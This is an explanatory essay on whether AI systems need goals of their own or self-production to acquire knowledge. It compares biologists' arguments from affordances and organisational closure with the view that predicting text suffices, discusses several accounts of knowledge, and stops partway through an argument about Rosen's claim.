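# Do AI systems need goals and self-organisation to acquire knowledge, or is learning patterns from data enough?

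## The two claims and the terms they use

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of what they seem to know by learning to predict text that people have written. A rat or a child learns in the course of staying alive, by moving about and finding out what its actions lead to. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much this difference matters. The necessity claim is that a system must have goals of its own, or must be self-organising, to acquire knowledge. The sufficiency claim is that learning statistical patterns from enough data yields knowledge, even if the system has no goals of its own. Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides do not always mean the same thing by "knowledge".

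The claims cannot both be true, but they could both be false. Imagine a robot with no goal that moves at random and records what happens. If it could learn things about the world that cannot be learned from any collection of records made by others, then goals would be unnecessary, but large-scale prediction from such records would not be enough. An objection to one claim therefore does not necessarily support the other.

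The answer matters for AI safety because some proposals, including Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", depend on building an AI that knows a great deal but has no goals. If knowledge requires goals, such an AI is impossible.

### Who holds the necessity claim

Theoretical biologists defend the most demanding version of the claim that acquiring knowledge requires goals and self-organisation. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that organisms get to know their surroundings by finding affordances, which are things an environment offers an agent for reaching its goals. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Nobody can list all such uses beforehand, and they argue that an algorithm can only work from categories someone has already supplied. They add that an algorithm has no needs, so nothing in its surroundings is an opportunity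 or a threat to it. They conclude that only organisms, including bacteria, can have goals in the relevant sense.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger extends the argument to language models. He grants that they perform astonishing feats of inference but denies that they are agents, because their goals always come from a programmer, designer or data scientist. He concludes that public debate should concentrate on the dangers of present narrow AI rather than on artificial agency, which he thinks extremely unlikely. His position has not softened since. The notes to *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, a July 2026 episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, describe the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

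Enactivists, who think the mind grows out of the activity by which a living thing sustains itself, start from similar premises. *The Problem of Meaning* links their view to the free energy principle, according to which organisms act to stay within the limited range of states in which they can survive. Active inference is the theory of perception and action that goes with this principle, and its supporters emphasise action. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo (2024) argues that an organism's internal model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of what the organism does. Acting therefore constantly tests the model, and on this view genuine understanding requires such testing. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They describe at length how animals learn through action, but concede that nobody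 yet knows which features of this process are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution.

Some reinforcement-learning researchers reach a related conclusion without relying on the biology of self-maintenance. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system tries actions and adjusts them to obtain more reward. Richard Sutton, one of its founders and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". He argues that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to do or say, so a system has nothing to check what it has learned against.

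These people hold different positions, as the example of a chess program that learns only from winning and losing shows. By Sutton's standard, the program has a goal, which is to get reward, even though engineers chose the reward. Jaeger would not count this as the program's own goal, because the engineers chose it. An active-inference researcher could accept that the program acts and sees the results, but still object that it has no body to keep going. "Goals of its own" can therefore mean either goals that a system pursues or goals that originate in it, and much of the dispute depends on which meaning someone has in mind.

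### Who holds the sufficiency claim

Defenders of large-scale prediction reply that a system can predict the text of the internet well only if it models the world the text describes. Patel made this argument to Sutton and added that language models contain the best world models AI has produced so far. A world model is an internal representation of hidden states of the world and of how they change, including under action. Sutton answered that language models mimic people, and that it is the people who have a model of the world.

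Patel's own position is milder than the sufficiency claim may suggest. He expects most future computing power to go into learning from experience, and he defends text prediction as the foundation for that learning. A commenter on the forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* went further, arguing that a system with no reward, only pressure to reduce prediction error, would still be intelligent because it has to form powerful abstractions to compress its data. Another commenter accepted that intelligence involves achieving goals but denied that the goals must belong to the intelligent system, since it is easy to imagine an intelligent servant.

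A few writers accept neither claim in full. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, agree with the biologists that present AI "agents" only appear to have agency. But they ask whether robust intelligence needs agents at all, and suggest that it might come from self-organisation in distributed or physical systems. They thus keep the self-organisation half of the necessity claim but doubt that goals are necessary.

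### How a language model is made, and where goals enter

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge fixed body of data. Text reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given those before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity that training tries to raise as

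$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{PT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its internal connections; D is the collection of texts; and x is one text of T tokens. If a text continues with "Paris" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the token adds the natural logarithm of 0.5, about −0.69, to the total. If the model had given it 0.9, the token would have added about −0.11, which is better. An algorithm works out which small changes to the weights would raise the total, makes them, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

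Patel said that the model has a goal during pretraining, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this cannot be a goal, since predicting the tokens does not influence them. If goal-directedness means acting to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and adjusting when obstructed, Sutton is right about pretraining, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Engineers have given the training procedure an objective, but that does not mean the model itself acts towards an end. Pretraining is also passive learning, meaning that the learner neither chose nor caused its data. However, the people who wrote the texts wanted things and described how they went about getting them, so a model that predicts their writing well has to learn a great deal about how goals shape behaviour.

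Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers train the model further on selected examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The examples reflect someone's judgement of what a good answer is, but the model is still fitting text that others supplied.

Reward training is a bigger change. The model produces its own outputs, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a human rater or a second model that predicts human ratings. In mathematics and programming, it is often an automatic check on whether the answer is right. This is normally the first point at which the model's outputs affect what it later learns from. It is also the first point at which success at a task, rather than accuracy in prediction, determines how the weights change. The goal is assigned, meaning that it is set from outside.

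Sources disagree about how much knowledge reward training adds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". If every attempt at a problem earns the same score, the algorithm has no basis for favouring one over another, so good behaviour has to appear in the model's outputs before training can strengthen it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the method with more, saying that systems such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning itself, with models discovering for themselves how to backtrack and check their own work. The two descriptions may be compatible if the pretrained models already did these things occasionally. The practical importance of this stage of training is less doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025,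 improvements in capability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used.

Finally, developers can turn the finished model into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, call tools such as a web browser, and read the results. The user typically states the goal in ordinary language. An agent told to book a flight may then set itself a subgoal that nobody mentioned, such as finding out which airports are near the destination. One could call that the system's own goal in a weak sense. Jaeger would answer that the subgoal derives from the user's goal and would disappear with it, and he would say the same of every goal introduced at the earlier stages.

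### The basic terms

The table gives plain meanings for five terms that recur throughout the dispute, each with an example from a bacterium and one from an AI system.

| Term | Meaning | In a bacterium | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Acting so as to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and adjusting when obstructed | Swimming up a nutrient gradient towards food | A coding agent rewriting a program until it passes its tests |
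| Coupling | A continuing loop in which a system's actions change what it senses next | Each stretch of swimming alters the nutrient concentration around it | The agent runs a command, reads the error message and tries another |
| Self-model | A system's representation of its own state, abilities or effects on the world | At most, mechanisms attuned to the likely results of its own movement | A language model's estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right |
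| Self-organisation | Order that arises from interactions among a system's parts without an outside plan | Protein chains folding into their working shapes | Detectors for edges and shapes forming in an image network during training |
| Self-production (autopoiesis) | Continually making and repairing one's own parts and boundary | Metabolism building the enzymes and membrane that keep metabolism going | None in current language models; some simulations imitate the pattern |

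The bacterium's self-model is the weakest entry. Jaeger says that all organisms have predictive models, but he uses the word broadly, for any internal process that functions in relation to the projected outcomes of an organism's actions, and he adds that such models need not represent anything. If a self-model has to be a representation, a bacterium may well lack one. Pezzulo and colleagues describe a simple case that is clearer, the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers held a worm still and recorded 109 of its neurons, the activity still fell into patterns corresponding to seven states of locomotion, such as moving forward or turning. The worm's nervous system appears to contain a compact model of what its own body can do, and rather little about the world outside.

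A goal-directed system's goal can be intrinsic or assigned. An intrinsic goal arises from the system's own organisation, and the standard example is an organism's goal of staying alive. An assigned goal is given to the system from outside, as with the coding agent in the table.

"Agent" is harder to define, and writers in this dispute often misunderstand one another because they use it in different senses. For Roli and colleagues, a bacterium is an agent because its behaviour originates partly in its own organisation. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) instead require that an agent's actions depend on what it has learned and experienced as an individual, which means an agent need not be alive. In their view, single-celled organisms fail this test because their reactions depend on their kind and not on their individual history. They thought the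 language models of the time failed too, but that adding memory and tools, as developers now routinely do, might change this.

### Why self-production is the stronger property

Self-organisation is common in nature and does not require life. Jaeger mentions hurricanes, eddies and candle flames, which all keep a stable form as long as energy flows through them. An organism does this too, but it also uses energy to build constraints, the structures that channel chemical processes in particular directions. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction without being used up in it. In a living cell, every constraint depends on at least one other constraint in the cell and helps to produce at least one other. For example, metabolism makes proteins and lipids, which fold and assemble into working parts only in the cell's regulated interior. That interior depends on a membrane and transport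 proteins, which metabolism has to make. Biologists call this circular dependence organisational closure. A candle flame lacks it, because the flame melts the wax that feeds it but does not make the wax or the wick.

Gradient training, the repeated adjustment of weights described above, is arguably self-organising in the way a flame is. No engineer designs the edge detectors in an image network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such features form automatically during training, with simple ones in the early layers and complex ones deeper down. This looks like order arising from the interaction of many parts. One reason for doubt is that engineers choose the objective and the data, which might count as an outside plan, although they do not plan the features themselves. Another is Jaeger's argument that the correlations a model extracts are not emergent in the way a flame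 is, because they were already in the data. This argument does not seem decisive, since the regularities in the data do not determine how a network will arrange its weights to capture them.

A language model does not produce itself, whether or not it organises itself. Its weights do not make the chips they run on, and a technician replaces any chip that fails. Jaeger accepts that software can simulate self-production, and notes that simple grid-based programs called cellular automata have done so for decades. But he denies that current AI methods are based on self-production, and doubts that a simulation could ever capture everything a living system can do.

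It is easy to mistake self-organisation for self-production, because living things have both, along with many feedback loops. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, complain that writers often confuse closure with self-organisation, feedback or recursive algorithms. If the necessity claim means that knowledge requires only self-organisation, a trained network might already qualify, and the claim would give no reason to doubt that language models know things. If it means that knowledge requires self-production, it would rule out every current language model, however much data its developers used and however many tools they gave it. Its defenders would then have to explain why a system must build and repair its own body to learn about the world.

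## What counts as knowledge, and which kind of need is claimed

If knowledge is defined as information that a system uses to maintain itself, only self-maintaining systems can know things. If it is defined as any reliable correlation with the world, a language model has plenty of knowledge, and even a thermometer has some. Either definition settles the dispute before anyone has looked at how any system learns. It therefore matters whether each definition is a good one, as well as what it implies for a goalless predictor, meaning a model that has only been pretrained.

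An example helps compare the definitions. A forager has to go left or right to find food, and starves if it picks the wrong side. The food is on each side equally often. The forager's brain is in one state when the food is on the left and another when it is on the right. A nearby camera has taken a photo showing which side the food is on. The forager and the camera each hold one bit of information about where the food is, but it is less clear that both know where it is.

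### Correlation with the world

That bit is a quantity of mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state of another. If X is the forager's brain state and Y is the side the food is on, then

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction is how often a combination occurs divided by how often it would occur if X and Y were unrelated. The "left" brain state and food on the left occur together half the time, but would do so only a quarter of the time if unrelated. The ratio is therefore 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The same holds for the right, so the average is one bit. The calculation for the photograph is identical.

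Knowledge seems to require more than carrying information, since smoke carries information about fire and nobody thinks smoke knows anything. If carrying information were enough, the forager, the camera and the goalless predictor would all have knowledge, the predictor because its weights depend on texts that depend on the world. The necessity claim would then be false for a trivial reason.

Measuring knowledge as mutual information with the world raises a further difficulty for language models. Processing data cannot increase the information it carries about the world, a result called the data processing inequality. Developers compute a model's weights from its training texts, so apart from what the engineers contribute, the weights hold no more information about the world than the texts do. By this measure, pretraining adds no knowledge and probably loses some. Anyone who believes that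 a language model learns something in pretraining must therefore have more than mutual information in mind, such as how the information is organised or what the system can do with it.

### Information that a system needs to survive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) tried to separate the correlations that mean something to a system from those that do not. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. They identify it by scrambling the correlation between system and environment and checking whether the system fares worse.

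This requires a measure of how well the system is keeping itself going, which they call a viability function. They use the negative of the entropy of the system's states at some later time τ:

$$V(p_{X_\tau})=\sum_{x_\tau}p(x_\tau)\log p(x_\tau)$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many states. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if entropy is high, the atoms are unlikely to be in one of those arrangements. Survival therefore requires low entropy, though low entropy does not guarantee survival.

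The next step is to scramble the information selectively. A function φ merges some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of semantic information S is the smallest amount of mutual information that can remain without changing the system's viability:

$$S=\min_{\phi}\; I_{\hat p^{\phi}}(X_0;Y_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\hat p^{\phi}_{X_\tau})=V(p_{X_\tau})$$

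Here p is the actual distribution and p̂ with the superscript φ is the distribution after the scrambling.

The forager and the camera illustrate a simplified version of the measure, with the probability of survival in place of entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention survival probability as a natural alternative, but it requires a list of the states in which the system counts as viable, which is extremely hard to draw up even for a bacterium. With its information intact, the forager always goes to the correct side and survives with probability 1. Scrambling pairs its brain state with a random side, so it goes the wrong way half the time and its chance of survival falls to 0.5. Merging left and right is the only possible scrambling here, and it lowers the forager's chance of survival, so the whole bit is semantic. The camera has no semantic information, because it lasts exactly as long when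 its photograph shows a random side.

Usually only part of a system's information is semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits of information. But it can eat at once if the food is in any of the three central locations, so scrambling its information about which of those three holds the food does it no harm. It needs only the remaining 1.37 bits or so. Information can also be harmful by this measure. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if someone scrambled what it senses.

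A goalless predictor seems to be like the camera. If someone scrambled the geographical information in its weights, the file would last just as long. But the result depends on the timescale and on what the researcher counts as the system. A company would soon withdraw a model that got basic geography wrong, and might run an accurate one for years. So if the system is all the running copies, information about geography does help to keep it in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundaries and timescale that maximise semantic information, and it is not obvious that this would exclude such a case.

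The measure would also be too narrow as a definition of knowledge, although it is not offered as one. It identifies the information that matters to a system's survival, and much human knowledge has no bearing on survival. Most people who know that Neptune has rings, for example, would live just as long without knowing it.

### Representation that can be wrong

A different approach tries to explain how beliefs can be false when natural signs, such as smoke from a fire, cannot. Many philosophers say that some internal states have a function, which they can fail to perform. A frog snaps at small black spots because, among its ancestors, such spots were usually flies and eating flies helped them reproduce. The frog's response therefore has the function of catching flies, and the frog makes an error when it snaps at a pellet. Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics, and Ruth Millikan is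 one of its best-known defenders.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that this approach makes meaning depend on a system's history. A bacterium that chemists assembled from scratch would have no evolutionary past, so on this view its states would mean nothing, even if it behaved exactly like a natural one. They also object that the approach applies only to things that have undergone natural selection. Some versions avoid this second problem by allowing learning, as well as natural selection, to create functions.

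Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this broader version to language models. They start from a puzzle described by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, but every definition leads only to more symbols. A language model computes with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but it seems to have the same problem. On their analysis, it lacks referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. They argue that a representation is grounded if it carries information about the thing and if selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information.

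They also argue that senses and a body do not solve the problem by themselves. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This model would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick. Like a language model, however, it would still be learning from data that people had generated through their own interactions with the world. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but that is a difference of degree.

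Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some language models do have grounded representations, particularly those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements determine the reward. Pretraining strengthens whatever helps a model predict text, even where the text is wrong, so the function of the model's internal states is arguably to track what people write. If raters reward true answers over false ones, training with human feedback also selects states for tracking the facts. Raters make mistakes too, so the difference is not absolute. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that some models achieve this grounding in limited domains without human feedback.

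On the function-based account, then, a goalless predictor might have representations of the world, and reward training would strengthen the case that it does. It does not follow that the model knows anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly avoid claiming that it does, and say that grounded states are probably not enough for knowledge. Their argument mainly removes one reason to think that a text-trained system could never have knowledge.

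### Whether knowledge has to show in action

The camera's bit does nothing, so one proposal is that a system knows a fact only if the fact affects what the system does. Flint (2021) considered this proposal in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He wanted to know what it means, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. After an opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), he rejected several candidate definitions as incomplete, including resemblance between a map and its territory, mutual information, and the tendency to bring about action. The series ends with a literature review, without a definition of his own.

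Counterexamples to these definitions are easy to find. A cloud may happen to be shaped like Ireland without containing any knowledge of Ireland, so resemblance is not enough. Knowledge doesn't require action either. If a hospital patient hears on the radio that a river abroad has flooded, and dies an hour later without having done anything about it, she still knew about the flood.

A natural fix is to require only that the information could guide action if the occasion arose. The patient then counts as knowing, since she could have told a nurse. A predictor without goals arguably counts too. When developers connect a model to tools and a user gives it a task, the resulting agent acts on information that was already in the weights. The task does not change the weights, so if the agent knows that Paris is in France, it is hard to see how the model could have lacked that knowledge a minute earlier.

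An engineer could connect the camera to a robot, but the robot would need further machinery to find the food in the photograph, and that machinery would do most of the processing. The model already turns a question about Paris into an answer, so the argument for crediting it with knowledge does not extend to the camera. Mutual information does not measure this difference in how readily the two systems can use their information.

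Knowledge includes knowing how to ride a bicycle and what coffee tastes like, as well as knowing facts. A system could know many facts about cycling and coffee without having either the skill or the experience. A test of factual recall therefore cannot refute the claim that skill requires goals, and a clumsy robot may still have factual knowledge.

The table gives the verdict of each account on the three examples.

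| What knowledge requires | Forager | Camera | Goalless predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the world | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Information needed for survival | Knows | Does not know | Does not know, unless staying in use counts as survival |
| A representation with a function, which can be wrong | Meets this condition | Has only the function its designers gave it | Disputed; the case is stronger after reward training |
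| An actual effect on action | Knows | Does not know | Does not know, unless its predictions count as actions |
| Information ready to guide action | Knows | Does not know | Arguably knows |

The forager meets every one of these standards, which may be why animals seem such clear cases of knowers. Animals have the correlation, the survival value, the function and the action together, so studying them does not show which of these knowledge requires. Language models have some of these features without the others, so two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it knows anything.

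### What it means to need a goal

The word "need" is as ambiguous as "knowledge". If goals are a constitutive need, they are part of what makes something knowledge, so a system without goals has none, however well it performs. Similarly, a perfect copy of a banknote is not genuine, because the central bank did not issue it. If goals are a causal need, a system without them could in principle have knowledge but has no way of acquiring it. If they are a practical need, a system without them can acquire knowledge, but only by using excessive amounts of data, computing power or time.

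These claims differ greatly in strength and are easy to confuse. Evidence that children learn language from far fewer words than a model does would support a practical need, but it would not show that the model has failed to learn the language. If a model passes an exam, that is evidence against a causal need for goals in acquiring whatever the exam tests. Someone who claims a constitutive need can still accept the result and deny that the model knows the answers.

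Arguments in the literature often mix constitutive and causal claims. Jaeger's argument that an algorithm's goals always come from someone else mainly supports a constitutive claim about agency. Roli and colleagues make a causal claim when they argue that algorithms cannot discover new uses for things, because its consequences could be observed. Pezzulo's view that genuine understanding requires testing a model through action could be either. It might mean that an untested model will turn out wrong, which is a causal claim, or that an untested model does not amount to understanding even if every detail is right, which is a constitutive one.

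A causal claim must also specify who needs the goals. The people who first measured the boiling point of nitrogen had goals, and they might never have found it otherwise, but others can learn the figure without measuring it. Language models learn from texts written by people with goals, so even if discovering something requires goals, learning it from a record might not. The necessity claim is about the learner's own goals, so showing that the writers had goals does not establish it.

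### Whether the goal must come from within

Each kind of need comes in two versions, because the goal may be intrinsic or assigned. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula works the same way for both, with only the source of V changing. An engineer builds a robot forager that earns a point whenever it reaches the food, but the food does nothing to keep the robot running. If V is the average score instead of survival, scrambling the robot's information lowers V from 1 to 0.5, exactly as it did for the animal.

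Predictive accuracy can also serve as V. Suppose a model reading a report about the food gives probability 0.99 to the correct side. Its average score, in the logarithmic measure used in pretraining, is about −0.01. If someone scrambles its information so that it backs the wrong side half the time, the average drops to about −2.31. The information matters a great deal, but relative to an objective that engineers chose for training. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would say that it has meaning for the person who assigned the goal, not for the system itself.

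Their own measure partly shares this problem, since the scientist also chooses the viability function. They reply that existence is a much less arbitrary standard than a particular reward, because it can be defined for any physical system and a system with almost any other goal must keep existing to achieve it. This reply shows why survival is a useful standard, but it also makes the two sorts of goal less distinct, since an agent with an assigned goal may have reason to keep itself running, at least until it has finished its task.

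People often learn things to meet goals that others have set. A conscript ordered to learn Morse code ends up knowing it. A defender of intrinsic goals can reply that the conscript obeys to avoid punishment, and that his desire to avoid it comes from his own nature. That is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the claim. A learner would need some intrinsic goals, but any particular piece of knowledge could serve an assigned goal or none at all. The defender still has to explain what the intrinsic goals contribute. The usual answer is that goals can only originate in self-production, and the arguments for it come from theoretical biology.

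Combining the kinds of need with the sources of goals gives six claims, and evidence bears on them very unequally.

| Kind of need | Intrinsic goals | Assigned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | No test of performance can decide it | No test of performance can decide it, though evidence can show whether a particular system has such a goal |
| Causal | One system without intrinsic goals that acquires the knowledge would refute it | One purely pretrained model that acquires the knowledge would refute it |
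| Practical | Comparisons of animals and machines bear on it, but the two differ in many other ways | Researchers can train the same learner with and without a reward and compare the costs |

The constitutive claims are meaningful even though experiments cannot decide them. We can judge a definition by whether it fits cases that nearly everyone agrees about, such as the patient and the radio, and whether it helps explain anything. If a system without goals of its own predicted, explained and planned as well as a person in every subject, the remaining disagreement would be about how to use the word "knowledge", unless the person's knowledge had some further effect that the system's lacked.

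The causal claims are testable only if both sides first agree on a test of knowledge that does not mention goals. Otherwise, defenders of the necessity claim can say that a successful model never had knowledge, and defenders of the sufficiency claim can say that a failing model needed more data. Success is more informative than failure, since one clear success refutes a claim that something is impossible, while a failure may be due to too little data or a poor training method.

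The practical claim is easiest to investigate for assigned goals, because researchers can change only the reward and keep the learner and the amount of computation fixed. Intrinsic goals are much harder to isolate, because nobody can remove a rat's interest in staying alive and leave everything else about it unchanged. If a rat learns a maze in a few trials, its speed might be due more to its evolved nervous system than to its wish for food.

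## The argument from self-producing organisms

Roli and colleagues give the most developed argument for intrinsic goals. They argue that only a self-producing system can have goals, and that algorithms therefore cannot learn certain things about the world that a crow, or even a bacterium, can.

1. An organism maintains a closed network of constraints, each of which depends on others in the network and helps to produce others.
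2. This closure gives the organism goals of its own, beginning with staying alive. Algorithms lack closure, so they have no goals.
3. Goals make affordances appear. A locked door is an obstacle only to someone who wants to get through it.
4. Nobody can list the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
5. An algorithm works only within a given set of categories.
6. Therefore algorithms cannot find new affordances, although organisms can.

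They add that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances, and conclude that algorithms will never amount to artificial general intelligence.

The list contains two arguments for the same conclusion, and one could fail even if the other holds. The argument from goals is that an algorithm has no goals, so it has no affordances to find. The argument from categories is that an algorithm cannot get beyond the concepts its makers gave it, whatever its goal. The first supports a constitutive need, because it is mostly about what counts as an affordance, while the second supports a causal need.

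### How closure is supposed to produce goals

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s. In 2015 Montévil and Mossio described organisational closure, the circular dependence found in living cells, more exactly as closure of constraints. They distinguished the processes in an organism from the constraints on those processes according to timescale. Blood vessels direct the flow of oxygen and hormones and stay much the same from one heartbeat to the next, so over that period they are constraints. Over a longer period the body has to repair them, and other constraints direct the repair.

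An organism's network of constraints changes all the time, but the organism remains the same one because each organised state grows out of an earlier one.

A system with closure alone could maintain itself but could not respond to its surroundings. Roli and colleagues therefore also require the system to regulate its own boundary, as a cell does when it controls what crosses its membrane. The system can then treat helpful and harmful things differently, and they say this is when things begin to matter to it. They count a system as choosing if its behaviour depends partly on its own organisation, even if it has no awareness.

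They deny that an AI agent does even this, because its inputs entirely determine its outputs. That is hard to accept for a trained network, since two networks with different weights respond differently to the same prompt. They could reply that the weights result from earlier inputs, but an organism's present organisation also results from its ancestry and past surroundings.

A clearer difference, according to Jaeger, is that a cell dies if it stops maintaining itself, whereas an engineer can store a program, delete it and load it again without affecting how well it runs. He also observes that a cell has no separate hardware and software, since its genes specify the enzymes that read them. A cell also makes its own equivalents of the sensors and motors that engineers supply to a robot. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which considers whether AI based on language models could be alive,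 raises this dependence on outside machinery as an objection to the idea. The gap is smaller under another definition of life the paper considers, because training turns electrical energy into the ordered structure of a trained model.

Jaeger is right that a language model has nothing at stake in being correct, but this doesn't explain what having something at stake adds to learning. Roli and colleagues try to explain it with an example.

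### The robot, the coconut and the engine block

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight, and throwing the coconuts at a wall does not break them. A person would soon think of smashing a coconut against a corner of the block, but Roli and colleagues argue that the robot would not.

Besides helping to drive a car, an engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor or hold wine bottles in its cylinders. Its use as a paperweight depends only on its weight, so that use doesn't imply that the block could crack a coconut. A planning program could deduce the new use if a programmer had given it the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, but then the programmer would have made the discovery.

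The robot could instead move about at random, bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But how would it know that these properties mattered, and that being able to push the block to the left did not? Opening the coconut may also require several properties of the block together, and finding one of them gives the robot no sign that it is closer. Roli and colleagues describe the search as "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

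Suppose the robot can do 100 different things at each step, and only one sequence of three steps opens the coconut. The robot might have to try all 100³, or one million, sequences to find it. If it could tell after each step whether it had chosen correctly, it would need at most 300 tries. The gap widens with each added step, so blind search is hopeless for long solutions.

This is a good argument against blind search, but it has little to do with intrinsic goals. The robot already has a goal, assigned by engineers, but it lacks any knowledge of what hard corners do to shells. A starving person without that knowledge would face the same million sequences, and hunger would not shorten the search.

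AI systems no longer have to start with so little knowledge. A language model's training texts describe many breakable objects and the things people use to break them. Roli and colleagues would reply that the answer was then implicit in the model's categories, so the model has discovered nothing. Chess programs often make moves that surprise their makers, but they argue that even these moves follow deductively from the program, and that we fail to foresee them only because our abilities are limited.

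If we accept this reply, no result could count against the argument, because an algorithm's failure to find a new use fits the argument and any use it does find is said to have been implicit all along. It is also unclear whether animals would pass the same test. Roli and colleagues credit Caledonian crows with real improvisation because the birds solve problems that take several steps and tools. But evolution and experience have shaped a crow's brain before it meets a problem, and nobody has shown that its solutions were not already implicit there.

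### The problem of relevance

The robot's difficulty in knowing that hardness matters is one case of a more general problem. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "relevance realisation" for the way an organism picks out the few features of its situation that matter to it. Which features matter depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. Water is like syrup to a paramecium, which has to drill through it, while a porpoise hardly notices the viscosity and needs a streamlined body.

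They contrast large and small worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem has a defined starting point, a goal and a set of permitted moves. Organisms live in a large world, where they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. An algorithm, they argue, never has to do this, because its programmers have already defined its world.

Their main argument against an algorithmic solution is a regress. To search for the relevant features, a program needs a search space, which is a defined range of things to consider. Choosing a good search space requires knowing what is relevant. If the program searches for a good one, that search needs its own search space, and so on without end. Rules of thumb can shorten a search, but the program has to recognise what sort of situation it is in before it can pick a suitable rule.

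Organisms would face the same regress if they had to choose everything by searching, so something must stop it. A bacterium responds to certain nutrients and toxins because of evolved mechanisms that it never had to choose. Training similarly leaves a network with dispositions to give some parts of its input more weight than others. The regress shows that no system can select its whole frame of reference by explicit search, but it doesn't rule out a computational way of stopping the regress.

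Jaeger and colleagues also describe how an organism balances competing strategies, such as exploring its surroundings and exploiting what it has already found, and keeps adjusting the balance as its situation and goals change. They acknowledge that algorithms can do something similar, but object that such algorithms rely on goals being given, and that real motivation requires precariousness, the constant danger of ceasing to exist.

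So the argument again depends on intrinsic goals. Things are relevant only relative to a goal, but an assigned goal seems to be enough. If someone asks a robot to open a coconut, the engine block's hardness is relevant and its colour is not, whether or not the robot could die.

### Does "cannot be listed" mean "cannot be computed"?

Nobody can list all the grammatical sentences of English, but a short program can produce new ones indefinitely, so something can be impossible to list in full and still be easy to compute. Roli and colleagues have an answer to this particular example. Grammar determines which strings of words are sentences, whereas no rule determines what counts as a use of an engine block. They say the problem is that the uses do not form a well-defined set, whether or not there are infinitely many.

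That may well be true, but a system can find a use without a rule that covers all uses. It needs a way to propose candidates and a way to check them, such as seeing whether the coconut opens.

A closer comparison comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet a program can run all the others in rotation, a step at a time, and eventually report every one that stops.

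Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism has no largest model, so that every formal model of it leaves out some behaviour. If C(M, b) means that an algorithmic model M captures behaviour b, Rosen's claim is

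$$\forall M\,\exists b\;\neg C(M,b)$$

To show that some behaviour is beyond every algorithm, one would need a different claim:

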